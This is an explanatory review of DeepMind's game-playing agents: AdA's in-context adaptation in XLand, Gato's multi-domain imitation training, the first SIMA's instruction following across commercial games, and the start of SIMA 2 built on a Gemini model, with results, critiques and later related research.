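The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more trials, and AdA's improved at least as steeply on most tasks. This is the basis for the claim that AdA adapts on a "human timescale". The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also compared the groups after dividing each group's results by that group's own maximum. This is a fairer way to compare how quickly the groups approached their best performance, but it cannot show which would have scored higher without the lag.

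One exception was "Spacer Tool", which people could solve but AdA could not. Touching or lifting two of the objects destroys them, so the player has to push them together with a third. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. Another exception was a version of "Small Workstation", which AdA could solve but people could not, even though all its rules were visible. The task requires handling eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off, so people probably struggled with control rather than understanding.

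The comparison also excludes what AdA and the human players learned before the test. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps a second, not counting its teacher's training. The human players had completed 23 practice tasks, but they also had a lifetime of experience with objects and tools.

### What the adaptation depends on

The researchers varied the parts of the system in separate experiments with different settings, so the results show which version performed best in each comparison but not how the effects rank.

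| What varied | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer-XL, all of equal size | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention recovered most of the difference, and the Transformer-XL did best. |
| Choice of training tasks | Random sampling, no-op filtering, PLR | Both curricula did much better than random sampling. PLR did best, especially with many trials. |
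| Size of the Transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger networks did better after equal numbers of steps, with the greatest gains in longer episodes. |
| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, again with the greatest gains in longer episodes. |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave better results, and the larger of two networks benefited more. |

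Whether larger networks perform better depends on which computation is held equal. Larger networks need more computation per step, so when the researchers gave every network the same total computation, the smallest could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. Performance then peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters. When they counted only the computation used for learning, not for playing, larger networks still had an advantage.

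The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. In one experiment, all tasks took place in an empty room, with thousands of different starting positions to keep the number of tasks about the same. Networks with more than 42 million parameters did worse there than smaller ones, whereas in varied worlds performance kept improving with size up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that experiment. The two groups of networks had different teachers, so the worlds may not be the only cause of the difference.

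Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with effective memory increased to 7,200 steps, kept adapting in episodes lasting more than half an hour. Longer memory alone did not help, because an agent trained on short episodes had never learned to use the extra memory.

### Demonstrations, and the likeness to language models

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, given three words and their translations into an invented language, it may translate a fourth by the same pattern. The researchers tried something similar with AdA. A fine-tuned teacher controlled AdA's character during the first trial, while AdA received the images and other observations as usual. AdA then took over for the remaining trials.

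On the hand-made tasks, AdA's median score was higher after a demonstration than without one for every number of trials, even though it had never trained with demonstrations of this kind. Demonstrations worked best for short routes and for solutions that needed no more than two rules. With three or more rules, AdA usually remembered only some of them and went back to exploring. It did not match the teacher's score on the median task.

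Demonstrations could also correct a bias. In two otherwise identical tasks, the player has to fetch either a yellow cube on the right or a black cube on the left. AdA tended to go to the black cube even when the goal was the yellow one. After a person demonstrated the correct route, it went to the yellow cube in the next trial. But the researchers tried human demonstrations on six tasks, and none of them enabled AdA to do something it couldn't do before.

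AdA and language models both adapt by using attention over recent information while their weights stay fixed. This ability does not require language. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) point out in *XLand-100B* that researchers first considered in-context learning a property of large language models but soon found it in small transformers too. But a language model usually receives examples that someone else has chosen, whereas AdA has to produce its own by acting, and may ruin the attempt by doing so.

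AdA also lacks almost all the knowledge that a language model gains from pretraining. Its goal is encoded as six numbers for the relation, the shapes and colours of two objects, and whether to negate the relation. It learns what these numbers mean only through training in XLand. A language model playing a crafting game might predict that wood and stone make an axe. AdA has learned only regularities in its own training tasks, for example that combining objects can produce new ones. This helps in other XLand tasks, but AdA has no knowledge from text about tools to apply to "Spacer Tool".

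### What later work has confirmed or limited

AdA is hard to reproduce because training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips and XLand was never public. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open, two-dimensional version of XLand that keeps the production rules and runs millions of steps a second. Their baseline agent also carries memory across trials, but it cannot see the goal or any of the rules.

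The baseline performed far below the optimum, and on the most varied set of tasks it still did so after a trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main training run. When Nikulin and colleagues left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on them than on familiar types. This suggests that experience alone is not enough. These results do not contradict AdA's, because the baseline used a plain recurrent memory and had no comparable curriculum. DeepMind had already found that such a memory failed in XLand 2.0.

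Pappalardo tackled the hidden goals directly. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained an agent in XLand-MiniGrid on goals that the system proposed for itself, without giving the acting policy a description of them. The system measures a goal's difficulty as

1 − (success rate over the last K episodes)

and prefers goals of medium difficulty. An "episode" here corresponds to one of AdA's trials. Early failures do not count, for much the same reason that PLR looks only at the last trial. The agent adapted better to new goals, rules and maps than agents trained from scratch or with other curricula. AdA's method of learning across attempts can therefore work without a stated goal, at least in small grid worlds.

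Another line of research replaces RL with supervised learning from recorded play. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to predict the actions of RL agents over their entire training, including their early mistakes, so the transformer may learn how to improve. To build the XLand-100B dataset, Nikulin and colleagues recorded such histories for nearly 30,000 tasks, which took 50,000 GPU hours. A transformer trained on a simpler companion dataset improved its average score on 1,024 unseen tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. It struggled as tasks required more rules, even on tasks from its training data. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a rival method that learns to predict the best action from a sample of experience, failed on even the simplest tasks.

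That method has since done better in other settings. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that a scaled-up version reached 78 to 102 per cent of the demonstrator's performance on unseen tasks in four control domains, including simulated driving. However, this version had expert demonstrations to follow, so the results measure imitation more than the kind of discovery AdA needs in "Wrong Pair Disappears".

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) gave a meta-trained transformer and two conventional RL agents the same experience of new planning tasks. The transformer did better, and could find a direct route to a reward after seeing only a roundabout one. Its advantage came from what it had already learned about similar tasks. AdA probably learns quickly for the same reason.

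A common theoretical account treats these agents as approximately Bayesian, meaning that they assign probabilities to the tasks they might be facing, update those probabilities with each observation and act accordingly. DeepMind notes that meta-RL can lead to optimal behaviour of this kind. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In these problems, the order of past results should not affect a Bayesian learner's choices. If the left option paid out once and the right option did not, the next choice should not depend on which was tried first.

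The Decision-Pretrained Transformer and two variants consistently failed this test, even when their decisions were about as good as those of a standard Bayesian method. Chen and colleagues did not test AdA, which learns differently and faces much harder tasks. Still, their results mean that efficient exploration is not enough to show Bayesian reasoning.

Transfer to new environments also remains difficult. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods on simulated robot tasks and found that all of them had trouble with entirely new environments, although more varied training helped. AdA, like the XLand agent, was tested within only one environment.

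Most work on in-context RL has used small models trained from scratch, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) observes, but researchers have recently begun to apply AdA's training principle to pretrained language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a language model for reward across several episodes, so that it gathers information early and uses it later, and the resulting model explored in more varied ways. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also found the approach feasible, but its context of 32,000 tokens kept the interactions fairly short, and it used only five training environments, whereas AdA drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

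## What did Gato gain from one network trained on text, images and control?

Unlike the XLand agent and AdA, Gato learned by imitating recorded behavior from many unrelated environments. It also trained on ordinary text and captioned images. Reed and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network could handle all of this, and whether such broad training would help it learn new tasks. Gato did reasonably well on most of its training tasks. On new tasks, earlier training on similar tasks helped most, while text and images gave little visible help with control.

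### Turning everything into tokens

Gato extends the next-token prediction of language models to games and robots by converting their data into tokens as well:

| Data | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into words and word fragments | A number from 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Kept as whole numbers | A number from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | Scaled to between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins | A number from 32,000 to 33,023 |
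| Images | Cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels | One vector per patch, computed by a small image network |

For example, a joint torque of 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Buttons and word fragments share some token numbers, so the network has to use the surrounding tokens to distinguish them.

A recording of an Atari game then becomes a long sequence: 20 patches for the first frame, a separator, the button the player pressed, 20 patches for the next frame, and so on. A transformer with 1.18 billion parameters processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Training minimises

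L = −Σₗ mₗ · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l and p is the probability that Gato assigned to it. The factor mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato never has to predict the next image or joint angle. On a web page, this is ordinary language modelling. On a recorded game, it is behavioural cloning, because the only tokens that count are the player's actions. When Gato plays, it outputs an action, the game responds with a new frame, and the frame joins the sequence.

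### Where the skills came from

Gato's 604 tasks include Atari games, 3D mazes, grid worlds with written instructions, simulated robots and a real robot arm. Most of the control data, which dominated the training mix, came from specialist RL agents, each trained on its own task. For some tasks, the researchers kept only episodes that reached at least 80 per cent of the specialist's usual best score. Gato therefore learned from successful play and saw few of the failures that had produced it. In a critique titled *Gato's Generalisation*, Sourbut (2022) points out that many specialists needed more than 100 million steps of experience each. Gato did no exploring of its own, so it depended on the exploring that the specialists had done.

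### Demonstrations as prompts

To teach Gato to recognise its task from a demonstration, the researchers began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, where the completed task is often visible.

Gato's prompt requires a recording of somebody already doing the task, and mostly selects among the skills the network has already learned. An instruction such as "open the drawer" can describe a task nobody has recorded, and an agent that understands the words can combine them in new ways.

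In principle, a demonstration could also teach Gato an unfamiliar task, as a demonstration in the first trial sometimes did for AdA. Reed and colleagues considered this but found that demonstrations were too long for Gato's context, so they fine-tuned it on new tasks instead. Sourbut estimates that Gato's 1,024-token context holds about 50 Atari frames, or a few seconds of play.

### Performance on the training tasks

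Reed and colleagues scored each simulated control task as

100 × (Gato's score − random score) / (specialist's score − random score)

If random play earns 20 points on a task and the specialist earns 220, Gato needs 120 points to score 50 per cent. It scored above 50 per cent on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That is a wide range for one network, but a score of 50 per cent can still mean rather poor play.

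Gato's results varied by domain. It exceeded 50 per cent on 44 of 45 Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated arm handles objects, but exceeded 90 per cent on only three. In DeepMind's Control Suite of simulated bodies, it passed 50 per cent on 21 of 30 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. It was weaker at text. It could caption photographs and hold a simple conversation, but its answers were often superficial or wrong.

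The researchers compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger versions performed better after the same amount of training data. They stopped at 1.18 billion because Gato had to control a real robot without delay. The experiment shows that a larger network can store and reproduce more skills, but it measured performance only on training tasks, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would cope better with a new game.

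A specialist trained only on Atari gives a better idea of how much Atari performance Gato lost by training on many domains. The specialist, a network of Gato's full size, beat the average human in 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. In the seven remaining games, the agents that supplied the data had not reached human level either. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap. That is plausible, since all of the specialist's capacity and training went to Atari, but training on the other domains did not make Gato better at Atari than the specialist.

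### Stacking blocks

In the robot experiments, Gato controlled an arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one, using five sets of shapes that were absent from training. It succeeded in 50.2 per cent of attempts on the real robot, compared with 49 per cent for a network trained only on stacking. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5 to 76.5 per cent depending on the shapes.

After fine-tuning on ten demonstrations, Gato matched the expert that had supplied them, and with 100 to 1,000 it did better. But the expert had learned on other shapes, so this does not mean that Gato outperformed a specialist in these blocks.

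The researchers then changed the goal to stacking a blue block on a green one, whereas all the stacking data in Gato's original training showed red on blue. They recorded 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning on this data, Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5 per cent. That network usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes lifted it onto the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

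This is Gato's clearest gain from earlier training. Captions and Atari probably contributed little to it, because Gato had already trained on hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes and mainly had to learn which block went where.

### Which data helped with new tasks?

To find out which data helped, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from training and fine-tuned several networks on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One network had trained on everything else, one only on data from the same domain as the new task, one only on text and images, and one started from random weights. All had 364 million parameters, to save computation.

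| New task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a moving cart (Control Suite) | Best | Second best | No better than random weights |
| Assemble parts with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Best, by a small but consistent margin | Second best | Worse than random weights |
| Collect apples in a 3D world (DM Lab) | No visible gain over the same domain | Close to the maximum reward of 19 | Better than random weights |
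| Boxing (Atari) | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

Training on data from the same domain helped in three of the four tasks. Adding all the other data helped further in two of those, neither of which uses images. But the added data included hundreds of other control tasks as well as text and images, so the extra benefit may have come entirely from the control data. The experiment did not include a network trained on all the control data and nothing else, which would have settled this.

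The apple task is the only one where training on text and images alone helped. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's simulated scenes look fairly natural, so a network trained to caption photographs already recognises some of what they contain. Sourbut suspects that nearly all the benefit comes from the image-processing part of the network, and proposes testing this by removing the images from training but keeping the text.

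The Boxing result is the most worrying because Boxing is the closest of the four tasks to a held-out environment. The other three resemble training tasks in their controls or scenery, whereas each Atari game has its own graphics, controls and strategy. Boxing is also the only one of the four where the earlier training hurt performance. One game is too few to establish a rule, as Sourbut also objects, but the result doesn't support the idea that playing 50 Atari games teaches a network how to play a new one.

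### One generalist or many specialists?

Reed and colleagues called Gato a "generalist agent" because the same weights control different bodies and handle different kinds of data. They did not claim that it could do any task unaided. They hypothesized that a network trained on many tasks could learn further ones from little extra data, and that scale would improve it. Nando de Freitas, a co-author, went much further on Twitter, where he declared "The Game is Over!" and wrote that reaching human-level AI was now about scale, by which he meant larger and more efficient models, better memory and more kinds of data.

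An opinion piece in The Next Web (2022) compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 games, rather than to one game that people can play in 600 ways. Sourbut similarly considers Gato no more general than the collection of specialists it copied. He guesses that the network recognises the task from the format of its input, then mostly uses behaviour it memorised separately for that task. He also notes that DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent of 2013, learned each game without demonstrations, using a network with about a thousandth of Gato's parameters.

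Evidence about Gato's internal workings is compatible with this guess but does not confirm it. When Reed and colleagues plotted the network's internal activity on 11 tasks, each task formed its own cluster, and related tasks lay near one another. The held-out pole task landed beside another Control Suite task. Sourbut's account would predict separate clusters, but the held-out task's position suggests that the network also represents some similarities between tasks, which it would not do if it had learned each task separately.

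Others disagreed with de Freitas's conclusion about scale. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus argued that Gato produced impressive results but also failed at basic comprehension, and that similar failures had persisted for decades as networks grew. He cited Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation. VentureBeat's *Is DeepMind’s Gato the world’s first AGI* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also thought new concepts were necessary.

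The LessWrong discussion *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication* takes a more favourable view, that merging hundreds of specialists into one model had become straightforward and that new tasks did not harm old ones. The first claim holds up well, but the second is too strong, because the Atari specialist did much better than the generalist.

Merging skills can be useful even without transfer. A single network is easier to deploy than hundreds, and it can learn from human demonstrations or from old agents that no longer exist. But a test of Gato's generality should compare it with the specialist closest to the new task, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Reed and colleagues instead compared Gato with networks trained from scratch and with differently pretrained versions of itself, so it remains unclear whether building a generalist first was worth the effort.

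### What later generalist models found

Gato's code and weights never became public, so Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues built JAT, an open model on the same principle, which they describe in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024). JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size. It represents each step of a game with just two vectors, one for the observation and one for the action, so its context covers 19 times as many Atari steps as Gato's. They also trained JAT to predict the next observation, which Gato does not do, and this improved its play. They still balanced the domains by hand, choosing how often some datasets appeared and how heavily errors counted.

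JAT performed competitively on its training tasks, but Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found in *REGENT* that it failed to improve meaningfully in new environments, even after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. They compared JAT with "Retrieve and Play", a simple method with no trained policy. It searches the demonstrations for the moment most similar to the present one and repeats the action the expert took then. Retrieve and Play did as well as the generalist agents or better, although for Atari it used an image network trained on photographs to judge similarity.

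Sridhar and colleagues then trained a transformer to make use of such retrieved examples. Their agent, REGENT, chooses its actions from the mixture

e^(−10d) · (retrieved action) + (1 − e^(−10d)) · (transformer's prediction)

where d is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the current situation and the closest recorded one. At d = 0 the agent simply copies the expert. At d = 0.1 the copied action has a weight of about 37 per cent, and at d = 0.5 less than 1 per cent. REGENT outperformed a fine-tuned JAT in unseen environments without any fine-tuning of its own, using a smaller network and a fraction of the data. It can adapt to a new Atari game from 10,000 recorded steps. Broad training on recordings can therefore help in a new game, provided that the network practises using examples from whichever game it is in. Gato's training included demonstrations too, but its short context left little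 room to learn from them.

Other work has found transfer mainly between similar tasks. *RoboCat* (2023), on a DeepMind robot agent based on Gato, reports signs of such transfer in fitting gears onto pegs. The agent did better when the base holding the pegs was in the same position as in the simulated training data. The researchers checked whether the human demonstrations simply favoured that position by training specialist agents on those demonstrations alone, and found no such bias.

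In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) pooled recordings from six agents that had the same goals in the same grid world but could make different moves. One shared network predicted what the agent should see over the next three steps, and a separate network for each agent predicted the moves that would lead there. Pooling improved task completion by up to 42.2 per cent over training on one agent's data. Because the agents shared a world and goals, much of what the shared network learned from one applied to the others.

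Games with less in common show weaker effects. *Gym-V* (2026) trained vision agents on one category of environment at a time and tested them on the others. In multi-turn games, training on the game itself helped most, and gains on other games were limited. Training on the ice-crossing game FrozenLake made agents worse at the number puzzle 2048. The researchers attribute the strongest harmful effects in their single-turn tasks to default strategies that work in one domain and fail in another. For instance, training on geometry may encourage an agent to read off an answer even in an algorithmic puzzle that requires working through the steps.

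Hoepner and colleagues write that Gato's method can produce transfer only if the tokenised recordings contain patterns that several tasks share. They add that training such policies from scratch takes a lot of computation, which is why researchers began building agents on pretrained multimodal models, including vision-language-action models such as RT-2.

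## How does the first SIMA follow instructions, and do its skills carry over between games?

Gato usually identified its task from a recording of a successful attempt, whereas SIMA received a short written instruction, such as "go to the spaceship". SIMA played every game through the same interface of screen, keyboard and mouse, so DeepMind could test whether training in some games helped an agent in others. An agent trained in many environments did much better than agents trained in only one, but in an unfamiliar game SIMA mostly managed only basic tasks.

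### One interface for every game

SIMA takes in the images on the screen and an instruction, and it responds with key presses, mouse movements and clicks. It has no access to a game's code or internal state, so developers don't need to build a special interface for each new game. However, the agent has to find everything it needs in the image, including small menu text, and it has to act quickly because a commercial game keeps running while the network computes its next action.

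Abi Raad and colleagues used seven commercial games. The player is a goat in Goat Simulator 3, a space explorer in No Man's Sky and a Viking in Valheim. Players build factories in Satisfactory, mine in Hydroneer, demolish buildings in Teardown and do odd jobs in a toy-like town in Wobbly Life. Google DeepMind's announcement, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), lists nine games, including Eco and Space Engineers. The later SIMA 2 report, however, describes Space Engineers as a new addition.

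The games are open-ended, so a player can do many things besides trying to win. In the talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, SIMA researcher Marino (2024) says the team looked for 3D worlds with this freedom, preferably ones that do not focus on violence.

SIMA also used four research environments. In Construction Lab, for example, the agent builds sculptures from blocks, and in Playhouse it handles toys and household objects. The four environments are simpler than the commercial games, but researchers can read their internal state to check automatically whether the agent has succeeded.

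### Two ways to connect words with actions

SIMA learned by behavioural cloning, so it needed recordings of people playing, matched with instructions. The team collected these in two ways.

In the first, one person played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to the same actions. This produces varied and natural play, but the instructions may not match what the player was trying to do. Suppose a player looking for copper happens to find a campfire and later labels the last ten seconds "go to the campfire". For most of that time the player did not know the campfire was there, so an agent trained on this clip learns to associate the instruction with movements that had another purpose.

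In the second, a "setter" watched the game and gave instructions to a "solver", who controlled the character. If the setter says "go to the campfire" and the solver turns around and walks there, the instruction caused the turn, which is why Google DeepMind calls such data "more causally correct". This order also matches how people use the finished agent, which receives an instruction before it acts.

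But the setter can see the screen and will tend to ask for things that make sense at that moment. A player standing beside a spaceship is likely to hear "get in the spaceship". An agent trained on this data could therefore learn to guess some instructions from the scene alone.

DeepMind had developed the setter-solver method in earlier work on a single simulated room. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the setter received a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something, then explored the room and turned the prompt into a specific instruction. The prompts ensured that the recordings covered a range of words and skills. Without them, people might have kept returning to a few favourite activities.

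For a larger study in Playhouse, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021) collected this kind of data from almost three years of play, with about 779,000 different instructions. The resulting agent succeeded in 75 per cent of its interactions with people who were not trying to trick it. SIMA applied the same approach to many worlds at once, most of them much more complicated than Playhouse.

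### From pixels and words to key presses

Two pretrained vision models process the screen. The first is SPARC, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions. Older encoders of this type compare a whole image with a whole caption, so they can lose details such as where an object is or which of two objects is red. SPARC also matches individual words with parts of the image.

Bica, Ilić and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training*, describe how this works. The model divides an image into P patches and computes how similar each patch is to a given word. It rescales these similarities so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and sets any value below 1/P to zero. The remaining values determine how much each patch contributes to a combined vector c:

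c = Σᵣ aᵣvᵣ, where aᵣ = sᵣ / (s₁ + … + s_P)

Here vᵣ is the vector for patch r, and sᵣ is its similarity to the word after small values have been set to zero. For example, suppose an image has four patches whose rescaled similarities to the word "dog" are 1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The threshold is 0.25, so only the first two patches count, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Training then pulls c towards the vector for "dog" and away from the vectors for the other words in the caption. A large dog can occupy many patches, all of which can contribute.

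The second vision model, Phenaki, adds information about movement. Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues (2022) built it to generate videos from text, and trained the main version on about 15 million captioned videos and a much larger number of captioned images. The model converts a video into tokens, hides a random share of them and learns to predict the hidden ones. To do this well, it has to represent how scenes usually change over time.

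An agent can use Phenaki's internal features without having it produce a finished video. *GATS* (2024), which also built an agent with Phenaki, turned off the masking and used these features to describe the recent frames. SIMA also uses features, combining those from both vision models after training the models further on images and video from some of its own environments.

The other parts of SIMA started from random weights. A text encoder processes the instruction, and a Transformer-XL, the type of memory AdA uses, tracks earlier steps. Further transformer layers combine the instruction, the visual features and the memory into a single representation. *One Agent, Many Environments*, DeepLearning.AI's summary, says that SPARC also encodes the instruction, but this conflicts with the SIMA 2 report.

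The policy then chooses eight actions in a row from this representation. The Playhouse agent also produced eight sets of movements for each observation, and the Interactive Agents Team found that this improved its performance. Predicting several actions may help because people often hold down a key for many frames. If the network only had to predict the next frame's action, it could usually be right by repeating the last one. Predicting eight actions requires it to anticipate more of the changes.

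In outline, training minimises

L = −log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊₇ | o≤ₜ, g) + (error in predicting goal completion)

where g is the instruction, o≤ₜ stands for the observations up to time t, and aₜ to aₜ₊₇ are the player's next eight actions. The first term is behavioural cloning. The second trains the network to predict whether the instruction has been completed, which gives it a reason to represent progress towards the goal as well as the player's habits. When SIMA plays, a further step called classifier-free guidance strengthens the instruction's influence on its actions.

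All of this applies to short tasks. SIMA trained on instructions that a player can complete in about ten seconds, such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map". DeepMind hoped future agents would do longer tasks, such as "Find resources and build a camp". With SIMA, a person would have to divide a task like that into small steps and give them one at a time.

### Three ways to judge success

An imitation agent can predict human actions well in recordings it has not trained on and still behave badly, so this test, though the simplest, is a poor guide to its behavior. The Interactive Agents Team found that changes which improved the predictions could make the agent behave worse, and that badly overfitted networks sometimes behaved better. A small error can also matter much more in play than in a recording, because it changes what the agent sees next.

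DeepMind had therefore already begun to judge agents by what they do. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) placed agents in the middle of recorded interactions, let them continue on their own for a fixed time, and had people rate the result. The ratings agreed well with those from live interaction. SIMA's tests similarly consist of a saved starting state, an instruction and a criterion for success. There were 1,485 tasks, judged in three ways:

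| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State of the environment | A program checks whether an object's height is above zero | Commercial games rarely make this information available |
| Text on the screen | Software looks for the word "raspberries" after the agent is told to collect some | Only works if the game displays a suitable message |
| Human judges | People watch a video and decide whether the agent went upstairs | Slow and expensive, and judges may disagree |

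The automatic methods can also accept a partly accidental success. Under the earlier rule, an agent could pass by briefly opening the right menu. For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind revised the tests to require that the text stay on the screen for several seconds in some tasks.

SIMA's success rate varied considerably across environments and types of task. Marino suggests that the agent had particular trouble with tasks that required precise control. This is plausible, because the agent commits to eight actions at a time while the game keeps running.

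### Comparison with experienced players

To find out how difficult the tasks were, Abi Raad and colleagues gave a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks to people who had played the game during data collection. The tasks ranged from walking forward to using a scanner to identify new animals. The judges did not know whether they were watching a person or an agent.

The experienced players succeeded in 60 per cent of the tasks and SIMA in 34 per cent. An agent trained without language managed 11 per cent, so at least some of SIMA's successes came from following the instructions rather than doing what a player would probably have done anyway.

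The human score is surprisingly low for people who knew the game. Some failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the spaceship's menu when told to recharge a mining tool. Judges could also disagree about ambiguous tasks, so even a perfect player might not have reached 100 per cent. SIMA's score was more than half that of experienced players under the same rules, but the comparison covers only one game and excludes the long-term planning that makes No Man's Sky difficult for people.

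### Do skills carry over?

The transfer experiment compared three kinds of agent in seven environments: Playhouse, WorldLab, Construction Lab, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. A specialist learned to act in only one environment, the main SIMA agent in all seven, and each leave-one-out agent in all but one. The researchers then tested each leave-one-out agent zero-shot in the omitted environment.

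The researchers set each specialist's score to 100 per cent and expressed the other scores relative to it:

| Agent | Learned to act in | Average relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | The test environment only | 100% |
| Leave-one-out agent | Every environment except the test environment | About 90% |
| Main SIMA agent | Every environment | 167% |

On average, SIMA was 67 per cent better than the specialists in relative terms. If a specialist completed 30 per cent of its tasks, an agent 67 per cent better would complete about 50 per cent.

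SIMA outperformed the specialist in all seven environments. Gato, by contrast, did much worse on Atari than a network trained only on Atari. One likely reason is that SIMA's environments have far more in common than Atari games do. In most 3D games, moving forward, turning around and picking up an object work in much the same way, and the words for these actions are the same. Marino's examples include getting into a purple car, a boat and a truck, all in different worlds.

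However, the main agent also had more training data than any specialist, because it learned from the specialist's recordings of the test game plus those from every other environment. The experiment therefore shows that adding data from other games helps, but not that varied data is better than an equal amount of extra data from the same game. For a developer with few recordings of a new game, knowing that data from other games helps may be more useful than knowing which kind of data is better.

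The leave-one-out agents provide a stricter test because they were trained without recordings of people acting in the test environment. On average, they scored about 90 per cent as high as specialists trained for that environment, according to the chart in Google DeepMind's announcement, though results varied between environments. Leave-one-out agents were good at common skills such as walking down a hill. They could also pick up an object of a given colour, since colours look similar everywhere and the left mouse button often means "grab" or "interact". Specialists were better at actions peculiar to their game.

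All the agents used the same pretrained vision models, which DeepMind had already tuned on images from some of the test environments, so an "unseen" environment was not always entirely new. A leave-one-out agent might never have learned to act in Valheim, for example, but still have used vision models tuned on images from the game. Part of the apparent transfer could have come from this familiarity.

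Goat Simulator 3 is the exception. The vision models had not been tuned on it, yet the leave-one-out agent performed about as well as the specialist, so familiar images cannot explain all of the transfer. This is the best evidence in the experiment that skills learned in other games helped in a new one, although it comes from a single game.

The researchers also trained each comparison agent only once, but trained the main SIMA agent with five random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and the order of its data. Two runs of the same method can produce noticeably different agents. Abi Raad and colleagues found that SIMA's advantage over the specialists was statistically significant across the tasks in every environment, but testing one trained network on many tasks doesn't measure how much a second network would have differed. SIMA's 67 per cent average advantage is large and consistent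 enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Small differences between a specialist and a leave-one-out agent in one environment are much less certain.

A score of 90 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the specialists themselves failed many tasks. Google DeepMind later tested the first SIMA in two games it hadn't trained on, using the stricter tests designed for SIMA 2. In ASKA, another Viking game, SIMA could generally do only very basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object next to it. It struggled to find a campfire, even though it had seen campfires in other games. In Minecraft it completed only two of 50 kinds of task: collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

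Google DeepMind suspects that Minecraft was difficult partly because of its abstract, blocky graphics and partly because many of its tasks require specific knowledge, such as which tool can mine a certain material. SIMA could acquire such knowledge only from recordings of other games.

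## What changed when a Gemini model became the agent in SIMA 2?

The first SIMA could learn what a campfire was only from recordings of people playing games. For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind took a Gemini model that had already learned about campfires, tools and Minecraft from text and images, and trained it to play. SIMA 2 succeeded at tasks about twice as often as the first SIMA in the games it trained on. It also completed a fair number of tasks in unfamiliar games, but lost some of Gemini's ability in mathematics and science.

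### Turning a language model into a player

SIMA 2 is a **vision-language-action model**, a pretrained vision-language model trained further to output actions. A vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs only text, so it can describe a screenshot of a closed door but can't press the key that opens it.

Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2 to write its actions as text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into keyboard and mouse commands. To turn right while walking, for instance, the agent writes which key to hold and how far to move the mouse. It can choose from 96 keys, mouse clicks and a set of mouse movements. Developers can also give each possible action its own token, much as Gato turned button presses and joint angles into numbers.

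Because actions are now text, the same model can also write replies to the user and notes to itself, which Google DeepMind calls "internal reasoning". At each step, SIMA 2 chooses which of these three kinds of text to produce. Its earlier reasoning and replies stay in its input for a while, along with the user's messages and the recent images. If it has just written that the target is the red house on the right, that sentence can influence its next key presses.

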